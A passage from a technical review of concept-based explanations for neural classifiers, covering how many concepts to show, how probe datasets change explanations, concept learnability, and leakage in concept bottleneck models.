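People could also predict outputs without understanding the concepts. With ProtoTEx, they found the odd one out only half the time for beer reviews, but predicted the model's output 95 percent of the time. The explanations stayed on screen and showed how much each concept contributed to the classes, so people could probably work out the answer from the contributions alone. They had also classified the same texts before without help, so some of the improvement may come from seeing them again.

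These tests used the same number of concepts for everyone. Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 50 concepts, but judged the results only with automatic measures. The number had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. With more than 20, a smaller share of the concepts had a clear meaning and more were redundant. Even with 20, only 12 to 17 had a clear meaning, depending on the task. These results indicate how many usable concepts the method can find, which may be fewer than people could handle.

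*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers using as many concepts as pass a quality check. The method starts with a list of attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and uses an image-segmentation model to look for them in pictures of that class. It keeps an attribute only if it appears in enough of the pictures and covers enough of the object. The explanation then maps where each remaining concept appears in a photograph. Elisha and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on human interpretability and faithfulness, but this result compares methods rather than numbers of concepts.

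### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are expensive, which makes it hard to test many explanation lengths and methods. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as participants instead and varied the number of extracted concepts from 3 to 500. More than 20,000 tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about $7.

In the full version of the test, the language model first read a description of the task and the most important concepts for each class. It then saw 20 texts, each with a classifier's output and the concepts behind it, and had to predict the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. It got no explanations for the new texts, since these could give away the answer. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40 texts, so a language model that labeled every text correctly would not match the classifier.

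The best number of concepts was often very high, but Poché and colleagues never showed the language model all of them. They displayed a concept only if it had at least about 5 percent of the total importance for some class. No class can have more than 20 such concepts, even if the method extracts 500. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how many concepts to extract than about how many to show.

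The choice of extraction method made a large difference. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds up activations by adding concepts and never subtracting them, ranked first overall. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent concepts, tied for second with sparse autoencoders. Two other standard methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below no explanation.

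Poché and colleagues suggest that the best methods did well partly because few of their concepts are active in any one text. The two worst methods pack as much information as possible into few dimensions. If they are right, having few active concepts per text is more useful than having few concepts in total. The experiment doesn't isolate this difference, though, because the methods also differ in other ways.

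Explanations helped GPT-4o-mini only when the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". With real names such as "surgeon", it seems to have classified the texts without using the concepts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warned about this problem.

Non-negative matrix factorisation also came first in a smaller set of tests with two versions of Google's Gemini. That makes the ranking less likely to be a quirk of one language model, but the researchers acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. The best number of concepts for a language model may also not suit people, who may hurry through a long list or stop reading it.

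## Does the explanation change with the dataset used to make it?

The explanation often changes with the dataset. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one image classifier with two different probe datasets, most of the concepts in the explanations changed. Part of such a change can be chance, because any two samples of images differ a little, and using larger samples reduces this part. Another part comes from real differences between the datasets, such as whether their photographs of bedrooms show the whole room, which remain even after adding more photographs of the same kind.

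### One classifier, two probe datasets

The classifier was the scene network from the bedroom example, trained on the Places365 collection. The researchers explained it once using ADE20k, which has 19,733 images, and once using Pascal, which has 10,103 images and the same kinds of labels. Each time, they made the explanations from 60 percent of the images and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

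They started with weighted sums of concepts. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for five of the ten scenes they picked at random.

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
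| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

In eight of the ten scenes, the two lists have exactly one concept in common, and in the other two they have none. A little of this is due to wording, as with the hardware store, where one list has "shelf" and the other "shelves". But most of the differences are larger. Someone could guess the hockey arena from the ADE20k list, but hardly from "plaything" and "road" in the other list.

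The lists might have differed even if both had come from the same dataset, because in any sparse fit, chance can decide which of several correlated concepts stays in. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report how much the lists change between two halves of ADE20k, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the change of dataset.

NetDissect, which names single neurons, gave similar results. In the layer before the decision layer, 123 neurons received a name with both datasets. The two names were very different for 60 of these neurons (49 percent) according to the paper's main text, or 69 (56 percent) according to its appendix. For example, neuron 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 257 was "tent" with ADE20k and "bus" with Pascal. Some of the remaining pairs were near-synonyms, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

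A neuron could respond to both of its concepts, so the researchers checked how well each of the 69 neurons matched its Pascal name in ADE20k and its ADE20k name in Pascal. Only seven passed NetDissect's threshold of 0.04 on such a check, so the researchers concluded that neurons with several meanings do not explain the result.

However, this check is unreliable for rare concepts. NetDissect compares a concept with the top 0.5 percent of image positions for a neuron. If horses fill only 0.01 percent of the image area in a dataset, even a neuron that responds to every horse can score at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which is below the threshold. Neuron 239 scored 0.011 for horses in ADE20k and zero for pool tables in Pascal. It may still respond to both, and get its name from whichever is more common in the dataset.

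### How two accurate classifiers can point in different directions

The largest differences were between concept activation vectors, the directions that TCAV uses to represent concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors for 32 concepts, each present in at least 1 percent of the images. They measured how well each vector detects its concept by the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than one without it, which would be 50 percent for guessing. The average was 92.0 percent for the ADE20k vectors and 88.1 percent for the Pascal vectors.

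Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The paper's 32 cosines have a mean of 0.087, which matches the average in its table, and a median of 0.078. The text gives the average as 0.078, so it probably reports the median. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", had a cosine of 0.267, or an angle of about 75 degrees. The two vectors for "sofa" detected the concept with scores of 95.9 and 91.2 percent, but their cosine was −0.009.

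For example, suppose a layer has only two units. Photographs with a sofa produce activations near (3, 3), and those without one produce activations near (1, 1). One classifier labels a photograph "sofa" if the first unit's activation is above 2, so its vector is (1, 0). Another applies the same rule to the second unit, so its vector is (0, 1). Both classify every photograph correctly, but their vectors are at right angles.

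The unit a classifier relies on depends on what else is in the photographs. If people also activate the second unit, it is a poor sign of a sofa in a dataset full of people, so the classifier will rely on the first. If armchairs activate the first unit, the classifier will rely on the second in a dataset full of armchairs. The layer in this experiment has 512 units, so the classifier could rely on many more than these two.

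The choice can reverse a TCAV result. If the network's score for "living room" rises by 2 for each step in the first unit and falls by 1 for each step in the second, the sensitivity to "sofa" is +2 with the first vector and −1 with the second. An analyst using the first vector would conclude that sofas raise the score, while one using the second would conclude that they lower it. In this example, adding a sofa moves a photograph from (1, 1) to (3, 3), which changes the score by 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = +2, so the second analyst is wrong even though the classifier behind the vector makes no mistakes.

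We therefore can't tell from a low cosine whether two vectors would identify different photographs as containing a sofa. To find out, an analyst has to apply the vector from one dataset to photographs from the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report that test, but later researchers have run it on other networks.

### Dogs, close-ups and missing scenes

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets do. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k images, or roughly 1,200 photographs compared with 100. If the network classifies several Pascal photographs of dogs in fields as cornfields, "dog" can get a large positive weight even if the network doesn't look for dogs when it identifies a cornfield. Some concepts differ less in frequency, such as chairs, which appear in 16.7 percent of ADE20k images and 13.5 percent of Pascal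 images.

Photographs of the same type of scene can also differ between datasets. Pascal images labelled as bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, whereas ADE20k images show whole bedrooms. A lamp or a tapestry can help identify a bedroom only if it is in the picture. The tree farm images in Pascal have people in them, unlike those in ADE20k.

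These comparisons make the explanation plausible but don't test it. A direct test would be to remove dogs from Pascal until they were as rare as in ADE20k, then check whether the cornfield explanations became more alike.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much of the network's behaviour could be learned from each probe dataset. They kept the network's features but replaced its decision layer with a new one, trained on the probe dataset to imitate the original predictions. The new layer matched the network's prediction for 63.7 percent of images with Pascal and 75.7 percent with ADE20k. Because the new layer could use all the network's features, while a concept-based explanation has only the concept labels, the researchers treat these figures as a strict upper limit on how much of the model such an explanation can account for.

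They ran the same test on a concept bottleneck model for birds, using test photographs from CUB, the dataset used to train the model. The new layer matched 89.3 percent of the predictions. They had expected a high figure because the training and test photographs are of the same kind.

The network's original decision layer would score 100 percent in this test, since it produced the predictions from the same features. The new layer falls short because the probe images don't provide enough information to recover the original weights. This may be because they differ from the training images or because there are too few of them. With 365 scenes, Pascal averages only 28 images per scene and ADE20k 54, and some scenes may hardly appear. Repeating the test with ADE20k cut to the size of Pascal would show how much of the 12-point gap is due to size. The bird model's higher figure doesn't show which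 reason matters more, because that model has fewer classes and a different design.

For the same reason, "strict" is too strong a word for the limit. A new layer with 512 weights for each of 365 scenes is hard to fit with so few images, so a short explanation, which has fewer weights to estimate, could sometimes do better. The test is still a useful warning, because if a new decision layer can't reproduce a third of the network's predictions, an explanation made from the same images probably can't either.

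### Noise that more data removes

Two analysts using the same dataset can get slightly different vectors for the same concept, because the result varies with each new set of random images. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) shows how fast this variation shrinks as the number of random examples grows.

They kept the concept examples fixed and added up the variance of all the vector's components. With N random examples, they proved under some mild conditions that

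variance ≈ C / N

for large N. C depends on the layer and on details of the fitting procedure. Twice as many random examples halve the variance, and four times as many halve the typical distance from the vector that an unlimited supply would give. To test the formula, they computed 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300. The variance fell at roughly this rate for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text.

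TCAV scores are less predictable. In many of the experiments, their variance fell at first and then levelled off while the vectors kept getting more stable. This happens because a TCAV score depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity. Suppose that out of 100 photographs of zebras, 60 have a clearly positive sensitivity to "striped", 20 a clearly negative one and 20 a sensitivity of almost zero. Tiny changes in the vector can flip the sign for those last 20, so the score can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

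Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from several runs, each with a modest number of random examples. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For uses that depend on the vector itself, such as steering a model, they recommend one run with as many examples as possible. They also suggest replacing the trained classifier with the difference between the average activations of the two groups, which was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time. In the sofa example, that difference is (2, 2) whichever unit is noisier, as long as people and armchairs are equally common in photographs with and without sofas.

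None of this makes vectors from different datasets agree. As N grows, each vector settles on a limit that depends on the concept examples and on the kind of images the random ones come from. If the limits for two datasets are a distance D apart, the average squared distance between the vectors is roughly

D² + C₁/N + C₂/N

where C₁ and C₂ are the constants for the two datasets. If D² is 1 and both constants are 50, the total is 3 with 50 random examples and 1.02 with 5,000. More data has removed nearly all the noise, but the difference between the datasets is unchanged.

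Noise could also contribute to the near-right angles in the Princeton experiment. A concept present in 1 percent of Pascal images has only about 60 positive examples in the training portion, which is few for a vector with 512 components. The 1/N rule applies to random examples, not concept examples, so we can't use it to estimate how much noise those 60 images add.

### Differences that remain

*Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) provides the best available comparison of the two effects. A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them, for example that a cottage is a kind of building. The paper's system uses one to identify what an analyst means by a concept. An analyst who enters "house" can choose between the building, the television drama, the dance music and the chamber of the US Congress. The system then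 collects matching images from Wikimedia Commons or sentences from Wikipedia.

The concept vectors stayed fairly similar across ten new sets of random examples when the concept examples stayed the same. Average cosines ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 for three concepts in two image models and two language models. In one of the image models, Wikimedia and Pascal images produced less similar vectors for five concepts, such as "bicycle" and "cat". The cosines between the Wikimedia and Pascal vectors were 0.15 to 0.35 before fine-tuning and 0.2 to 0.5 afterwards.

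Changing the dataset seems to matter more than changing the random examples, but the two tests used different concepts. Changing the dataset also replaced the concept images, and 200 new bicycle photographs from Wikimedia might have changed the vector too. Comparing the vectors from two separate sets of Wikimedia bicycle photographs would show how much.

In the same image model before fine-tuning, vectors for different kinds of fruit, all made from Wikimedia images, had an average cosine similarity of 0.39. On average, the vectors for two different fruits were therefore more alike than the vectors for the same concept from two datasets. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different concepts and average over layers in different ways.

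Tětková and colleagues also tested whether classifiers trained on Wikimedia images could find the same concepts in Pascal images. In the later layers, accuracy was 65 to 85 percent before fine-tuning and 73 to 97 percent afterwards, compared with 80 to 90 percent on Wikimedia images. Guessing would give 50 percent. Many of the vectors therefore still worked for detecting their concept in the other dataset, although the vectors from the two datasets pointed in quite different directions. This is reassuring for detecting concepts, but less so for TCAV, where the direction determines the result.

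The researchers describe concepts from knowledge graphs as robust. However, they did not draw new random examples for concept sets from other sources, so the study doesn't show that these concepts are more stable than others. Their clearest advantage is the number of images available. Wikimedia has 31,158 images of cats, while Pascal has 1,080. With 30 or 50 examples, accuracy was low and varied between layers for some concepts, and it was highest with 1,000. A large collection can therefore reduce noise, but its photographs may still differ from those the model was trained on.

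### What else a vector picks up

A concept vector's meaning can depend as much on the examples without the concept as on the examples with it. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found a case of this in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They trained vectors for medical concepts such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The classifiers were right 50 to 65 percent of the time with random skin images as negative examples, and 60 to 75 percent of the time when the negative examples were images that experts had labelled as lacking such structures.

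But among the more accurate vectors, those for concepts with opposite meanings were often more similar to each other than to any others. The vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures, and zero or less with every other concept's vector. This is probably because both vectors point away from the same negative images, so both partly represent the presence of vascular structures. The pattern disappeared when the negative images were random. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could support meaningful TCAV scores.

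A concept's vector also depends on where the concept appears in the probe images. A vector trained on images with stripes on the left represents stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. In the melanoma study, the vector for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images made the classifier more accurate, although the vector still depended on some sides more than others. An analyst who notices this kind of bias can correct it without a new dataset.

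Results can also vary between layers when the probe dataset stays the same. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on one class when measured in one layer and a negative influence when measured in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93 percent accurate in every layer. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, the layers were evenly split between positive and negative influence in only 2.1 percent of the combinations of class and concept that Nicolson and colleagues tested. They advise analysts to compute vectors in several layers before drawing a conclusion.

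### Should the probe data match the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from their experiment that explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

The conclusion makes most sense for the weighted sums, which summarise how concepts and predictions go together in one collection of images. A summary of Pascal may not be accurate for ADE20k. But the experiment shows only that the summaries differ, and doesn't show that either fails on the other dataset. A direct test would count how often the ADE20k explanation picks the network's class for Pascal images, and vice versa. The results from Wikimedia suggest that "only" is too strong for concept vectors, since many of them still worked on Pascal.

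A neuron's name is supposed to describe what the neuron responds to in general, so if two datasets produce conflicting names, at least one is wrong or incomplete. If neuron 239 responds to both horses and pool tables, an analyst needs both datasets to find that out, and would miss one of the two by using only the dataset closer to the training data.

Another disadvantage of matching the training data is that it reproduces any coincidences there. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. Colour was irrelevant to one class, "striped triangles". The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, which suggests that it didn't rely on colour. But "red" still got a high TCAV score, because its vector was similar to the one for "triangle". When colour and shape were independent,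 only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers.

To separate red from triangles, an analyst would need images of red squares, and a probe dataset that matches the training data has none. Even red squares may not be enough if the network represents both concepts with the same units. The best data therefore depends on the question. Images like the training data are suitable for describing how the model usually behaves. Testing whether it relies on a coincidence requires images in which the coincidence doesn't hold, and predicting its behavior in a new setting requires images from that setting.

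Analysts often have little choice of dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels, and they call for more. An analyst who has two suitable datasets can explain the model with each and treat any concept that appears in only one explanation as uncertain.

### The same problem in language models

Explanations of language models have a similar problem. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT, or a direction combining several neurons, could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another, when it actually responded to something more complicated. They called this an interpretability illusion and traced it partly to the shape of BERT's activation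 space and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection. They advised researchers to test an interpretation on several collections.

Sparse autoencoders don't use a fixed list of concepts, but the units they learn, called latents, also depend on the training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared each with one trained on 500 million.

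The researchers paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the larger run. They counted the two as the same only if the directions they read from had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the directions they write to did too. The table gives the percentage of latents that passed for two designs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model.

| Training data | BatchTopK design | ReLU design |
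|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million tokens | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million tokens | 28.9 | 47.3 |

The autoencoders trained on less text reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction is not evidence that another run would find the same latents. In one example, a latent from the smallest run responded to words about medicine, especially cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

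The agreement may be too high. In two of the three printed examples, the paired latents have the same index number, which suggests that both runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, reported that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points learn substantially different latents. More data won't necessarily remove that variation. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will converge on the same latents if certain conditions hold, including that a single dictionary fits the data best. If several dictionaries fit equally well, the starting point can determine which one a run finds, however much text it uses.

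The results also depended on how the researchers selected activations. Random selection gave better reconstruction than picking activations as far apart as possible, which favours unusually large ones. But the spread-out selection did better in 79 percent of comparisons on an automatic test of whether a language model could describe what each latent responds to.

All the text in these experiments came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The results therefore show what happens with more text of the same kind, but they don't show whether an autoencoder trained on medical records or computer code would find the same latents.

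## Are the concepts easier to learn than the classes they explain?

The concepts are usually harder to learn. If a network recognises bedrooms by finding beds, it should be able to detect beds at least as well as bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption and found that most concepts were much harder to learn than the classes. Their method probably exaggerates the gap, and a concept that is hard to detect can still be part of a correct explanation.

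### Comparing rare things with common ones

Classifiers are usually scored by average precision, which is calculated from a ranking of images. As Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a classifier for "car" gives every image a confidence score, so the images can be ranked without choosing a cut-off in advance. At any cut-off, recall is the share of car images that score above it, and precision is the share of images above it that show a car. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each car image in the ranking.

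Precision depends on the base rate b, which is the share of images that show the thing. If f is the share of the other images that the classifier wrongly accepts, then

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate f of 0.01. If one image in five shows the thing, its precision is about 93 percent. If only one in 365 does, the same classifier's precision is about 12 percent, because false alarms from all the other images outnumber the correct detections.

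Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, corrected for this by calculating precision as if every category had the same number of examples:

normalized precision = R × N / (R × N + F)

R is recall, F is the number of false detections, and N is a constant that replaces the category's real number of examples. Averaging this over the examples gives normalized average precision. The correction can change which category scores higher. On a dataset with 4,528 people and 244 cows, one detector had an average precision of 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows. After normalization, it scored 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows.

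Ramaswamy and colleagues used the base rate of a typical class, which is 1/365 for scenes and 1/200 for birds. At those rates, a random ranking would score about 0.3 percent for scenes and 0.5 percent for birds.

### Toilets are harder to detect than bathrooms

To measure learnability, the researchers ran the probe images through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier for each concept on the resulting features. They took the scene concepts from Broden and used only those with more than ten examples. For the classes, they used the predictions of the models they wanted to explain.

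The median normalized average precision was 7.6 percent for the Broden concepts and 37.5 percent for the Places365 scenes. The gap was wider for birds, with a median of 2.3 percent for the concepts and 65.9 percent for the species.

These low scores are compatible with the results for ADE20k, where concept activation vectors ranked an image with the concept above one without it 92 percent of the time. A classifier can rank pairs of images well and still be poor at picking out a rare concept. If the scores of images with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier that ranks this well accepts about 2.3 percent of the images without the concept when it finds half of those with it. If one in 365 images has the concept, its precision is then only about 5.5 percent.

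The explanation for a class could still consist of the easier concepts. To check this, the researchers picked ten scenes at random and looked at the five concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition ranked as most important for each. The table gives the scores, in percent, for five of these scenes.

| Scene | Score | Easier concepts | Harder concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | none | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
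| Kitchen | 33.9 | none | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, door frame 2.8 |
| Art gallery | 27.4 | binder 42.6 | drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Indoor shop | 20.4 | shanties 72.5 | patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |
| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9 | ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

Of the 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than their scenes, although a few, such as "ride", were only slightly harder. All ten scenes had at least one harder concept, but that alone is weak evidence, because 97 percent of scenes would have one if each concept were equally likely to be easier or harder than its scene.

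In the bedroom example, 33 of the 37 concepts in the sum were harder to learn than "bedroom". The exceptions were bed, sky, wall and ceiling.

### Is the comparison fair?

The classes had much more training data than the concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues say Places365 has between one and two million training images, or several thousand per scene, whereas ADE20k has fewer than 20,000 images. If the researchers divided the images as they did in their other experiments, a concept with eleven examples had about seven for training and two for testing.

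A whole network was also trained to recognise the classes, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues partly checked whether this mattered by repeating the test with features from a network trained on Places365, and they report no significant difference. This makes it less likely that unsuitable features explain the gap for scenes, but the concepts still had few examples. A fairer test would also train linear classifiers for the scenes, using the same features and equally few examples.

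In the bird comparison, the species scores came from a concept bottleneck model trained on bird photographs, but Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the concepts with linear classifiers on the ImageNet network. The median of 2.3 percent therefore doesn't measure how well the bottleneck model predicts its own concepts.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain all the low scores. Roller coasters and shanties have much higher scores than paintings and cups, though they are probably rarer in ADE20k. They also tend to fill a photograph, while a cup may take up only a few pixels. Still, the score for a rare concept may be based on only a few test images.

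Missing labels could lower the scores of common concepts considerably. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 images show a cup, and the annotators labelled 900 of them but overlooked the other 100. A perfect cup detector would accept all 1,000 images, and the test would count 100 of those as false detections. Its ordinary precision would be 90 percent. With a base rate of 1/365, N is about 27, so its normalized precision would be

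27.4 / (27.4 + 100) = 0.215

A perfect detector would therefore score about 22 percent, well below the median scene, if the unlabelled cups were spread evenly through its ranking. For a class that really makes up about 1/365 of the images, missing one label in ten would mean only about three false detections, and the score would stay near 90 percent. So the method that makes rare and common things comparable also magnifies the effect of missing labels for common things. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how many labels are missing, so it is unclear how much of the gap missing labels explain.

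Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that random errors in the training labels can cancel out during training, but consistent ones cannot. For example, if "sky" and "clouds" always get the same label, a classifier cannot learn to tell them apart. If annotators consistently overlook cups in the background, a classifier may learn to find only cups in the foreground.

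### Does a correct explanation need learnable concepts?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain.

The argument is strongest for explanations made after training. The weighted sum for "bedroom" takes its concepts from human labels, so it can include "drinking-glass" even if the network can't detect drinking glasses. The weight would then reflect only that rooms with drinking glasses tend to look different in other ways. If no classifier can find a concept in any of the network's layers, the network is very unlikely to be using it.

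But a concept can be harder to learn than the class it helps explain. Suppose that bathrooms always contain five particular objects, other rooms contain none of them, and the network has a detector for each object that is right 70 percent of the time. If the detectors make their mistakes independently and the network follows the majority, it identifies the room correctly 84 percent of the time. With fifteen such objects, it would be right 95 percent of the time. The class is then easier to detect than any of the concepts, even though an explanation that lists the objects is correct. In practice, a dark or blurred photograph may cause several detectors to fail at once, which would reduce the gain from combining them.

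A concept may also be easier to detect in the class it explains than elsewhere. A bathtub may be large and in plain view in a photograph of a bathroom but barely visible through a door in a photograph of a bedroom. The learnability score covers both photographs, but the network needs to detect the bathtub only in the first.

A network can base its answer on a concept it has wrongly detected. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a photograph of a strainer that their concept bottleneck model classified as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat. The score for "a hat" was high, and when the researchers set it to zero, the prediction changed to "strainer". So "a hat" correctly explained the model's answer, even though the model was wrong about the hat. This argument works because the concept scores are part of a concept bottleneck model's calculation, which is not guaranteed for the concepts in an explanation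 fitted afterwards.

Applying the recommendation to the ten scenes would also have odd results. The explanation of the art gallery would lose "painting" and "sculpture" and keep only "binder", and the indoor shop would keep only "shanties". The bathroom and the kitchen would have no concepts left. A network does not necessarily use the concepts that are easy to learn, and some of the best explanations may consist of objects that are small or often hidden.

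It is easier to defend the weaker requirement that an analyst be able to detect the concept in the network's activations clearly better than chance. Even meeting this requirement shows only that the information is available to the network. To find out whether the network uses it, an analyst could change the concept in an image and see whether the prediction changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to make such images.

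### Filtering out poorly learned concepts

The label-free concept bottleneck model removes concepts that are too hard to learn. GPT-3 proposes the concepts from the names of the classes, so some may not appear in the images. One filter removes a concept if its five best-matching training images have a low average CLIP score. A later filter compares each trained unit with CLIP's scores on new images and removes the unit if their similarity is below 0.45 out of a maximum of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues chose that threshold by hand.

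GPT-3 generated 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Filters for length and repetition reduced these to 154. The visibility filter then removed seven and the similarity filter removed five, leaving 142.

Some of these decisions look wrong. The visibility filter removed "legs" and "long legs", although the classes include horses and deer. The similarity filter removed "a wheel", although the classes also include cars and trucks. CLIP gives lower scores to low-resolution images, so it may have failed to recognise these parts. The filters' results therefore depend on how well CLIP recognises concepts as well as on what the images contain.

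Filtering hardly affected accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.26 percent with all the filters and 86.56 percent with none. On ImageNet, switching off the visibility filter raised the number of concepts from 4,380 to 4,478, and switching off the similarity filter raised it to 4,462, but accuracy stayed within 0.03 points of 71.89 percent each time. Class accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which concepts a model has learned.

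Oikarinen and colleagues also asked people whether the units in the finished ImageNet model matched their names. For each of 4,505 units, three Mechanical Turk workers saw the ten images that activated it most and rated whether its name fitted. They agreed or strongly agreed that it did in 76.4 percent of ratings, compared with 65.2 percent for automatically named units in an ordinary ResNet-50. But this tests a unit only on the images that activate it most, so a "bed" unit that responded to ten obvious beds and missed thousands of others could still get the highest rating.

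In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared concept predictions with human labels. They tested three types of concept bottleneck model on three datasets. All three types, including the label-free one, learn their concepts from image-text models. The models all used the human annotators' vocabulary, so a poor choice of concepts could not explain the results.

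The labels from the image-text models sometimes differed considerably from the human labels. Many of the models predicted the right class from low-quality concepts, and class accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to tell male celebrities from female ones. They don't measure concept quality by plain accuracy because it is misleading for rare concepts. If only one photograph in a hundred shows a necktie, a classifier that never detects one is 99 percent accurate.

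Even a concept that a classifier learns well from the probe dataset may be hard to detect in the images the model works with. Schmalwasser and colleagues give an upper limit for the resulting error. Leaving out two terms that they treat as constant or negligible, it is

error on the model's images ≤ error on the probe images + ½ × difference between the datasets

They estimate the difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If it succeeds easily, the concepts may be much less reliable on the model's images than on the probe dataset. But a high limit on the error doesn't prove that the error is high, because the datasets may differ in ways that don't affect the concept, such as the colour of the lighting. Human labels for even a small sample of the model's own images would measure the error directly.

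## Can a short concept explanation misstate the model's reasons?

A short concept explanation can misstate the model's reasons even when every concept in it is present in the picture. A concept bottleneck model usually passes on a score for each concept instead of a yes or no, and the exact score can carry information about the class that isn't part of the named concept. Researchers call this leakage. Allowing only a few concepts per class limits leakage, but it doesn't make the concepts' names accurate.

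### A red wing that gives away the species

Suppose two bird species, A and B, are equally common and always have red wings. A detector for "red wing" gives a score of 0.95 for species A and 0.75 for species B, perhaps because the red patch is smaller on species B. Any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, so the detector is always right. A decision layer that outputs "A" for scores above 0.85 and "B" otherwise is also always right, even though knowing that a bird has red wings can't help tell the two species apart.

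The explanation "species A, because of its red wing" then describes the bird correctly but misstates the model's reason. Leakage also interferes with corrections. Suppose the model correctly identifies a bird as species B and gives "red wing" a score of 0.75. If a birdwatcher raises the score to 1 because the wing is plainly red, the model changes its answer to A.

Margeloiu and colleagues reported in 2021 that concept scores contain more information than the concepts. They attributed this leakage to training the detectors and the decision layer together, which favours any score that helps to predict the class. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs when researchers train the detectors first, without the class labels.

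Mahinpei and colleagues removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score "is 4" and "is 5", so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network had to use the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. Half the digits were odd, so it should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. They explain that a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between examples and non-examples of the concept, and that this distance varies with other properties of the image. Training penalises errors in predicting the concept but doesn't penalise extra information in the score, so the scores can pass on information that the concept names don't describe.

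Leakage can also hide a gap in the list of concepts. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. Those two determine the class only when they agree, which is half the time, so a model using only those two could be right at most 75 percent of the time. Some jointly trained models exceeded 90 percent because their two scores also carried information about the third concept. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would conclude that two concepts were enough.

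### Measuring leakage and rounding the scores

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores add about the class once the yes-or-no answers are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

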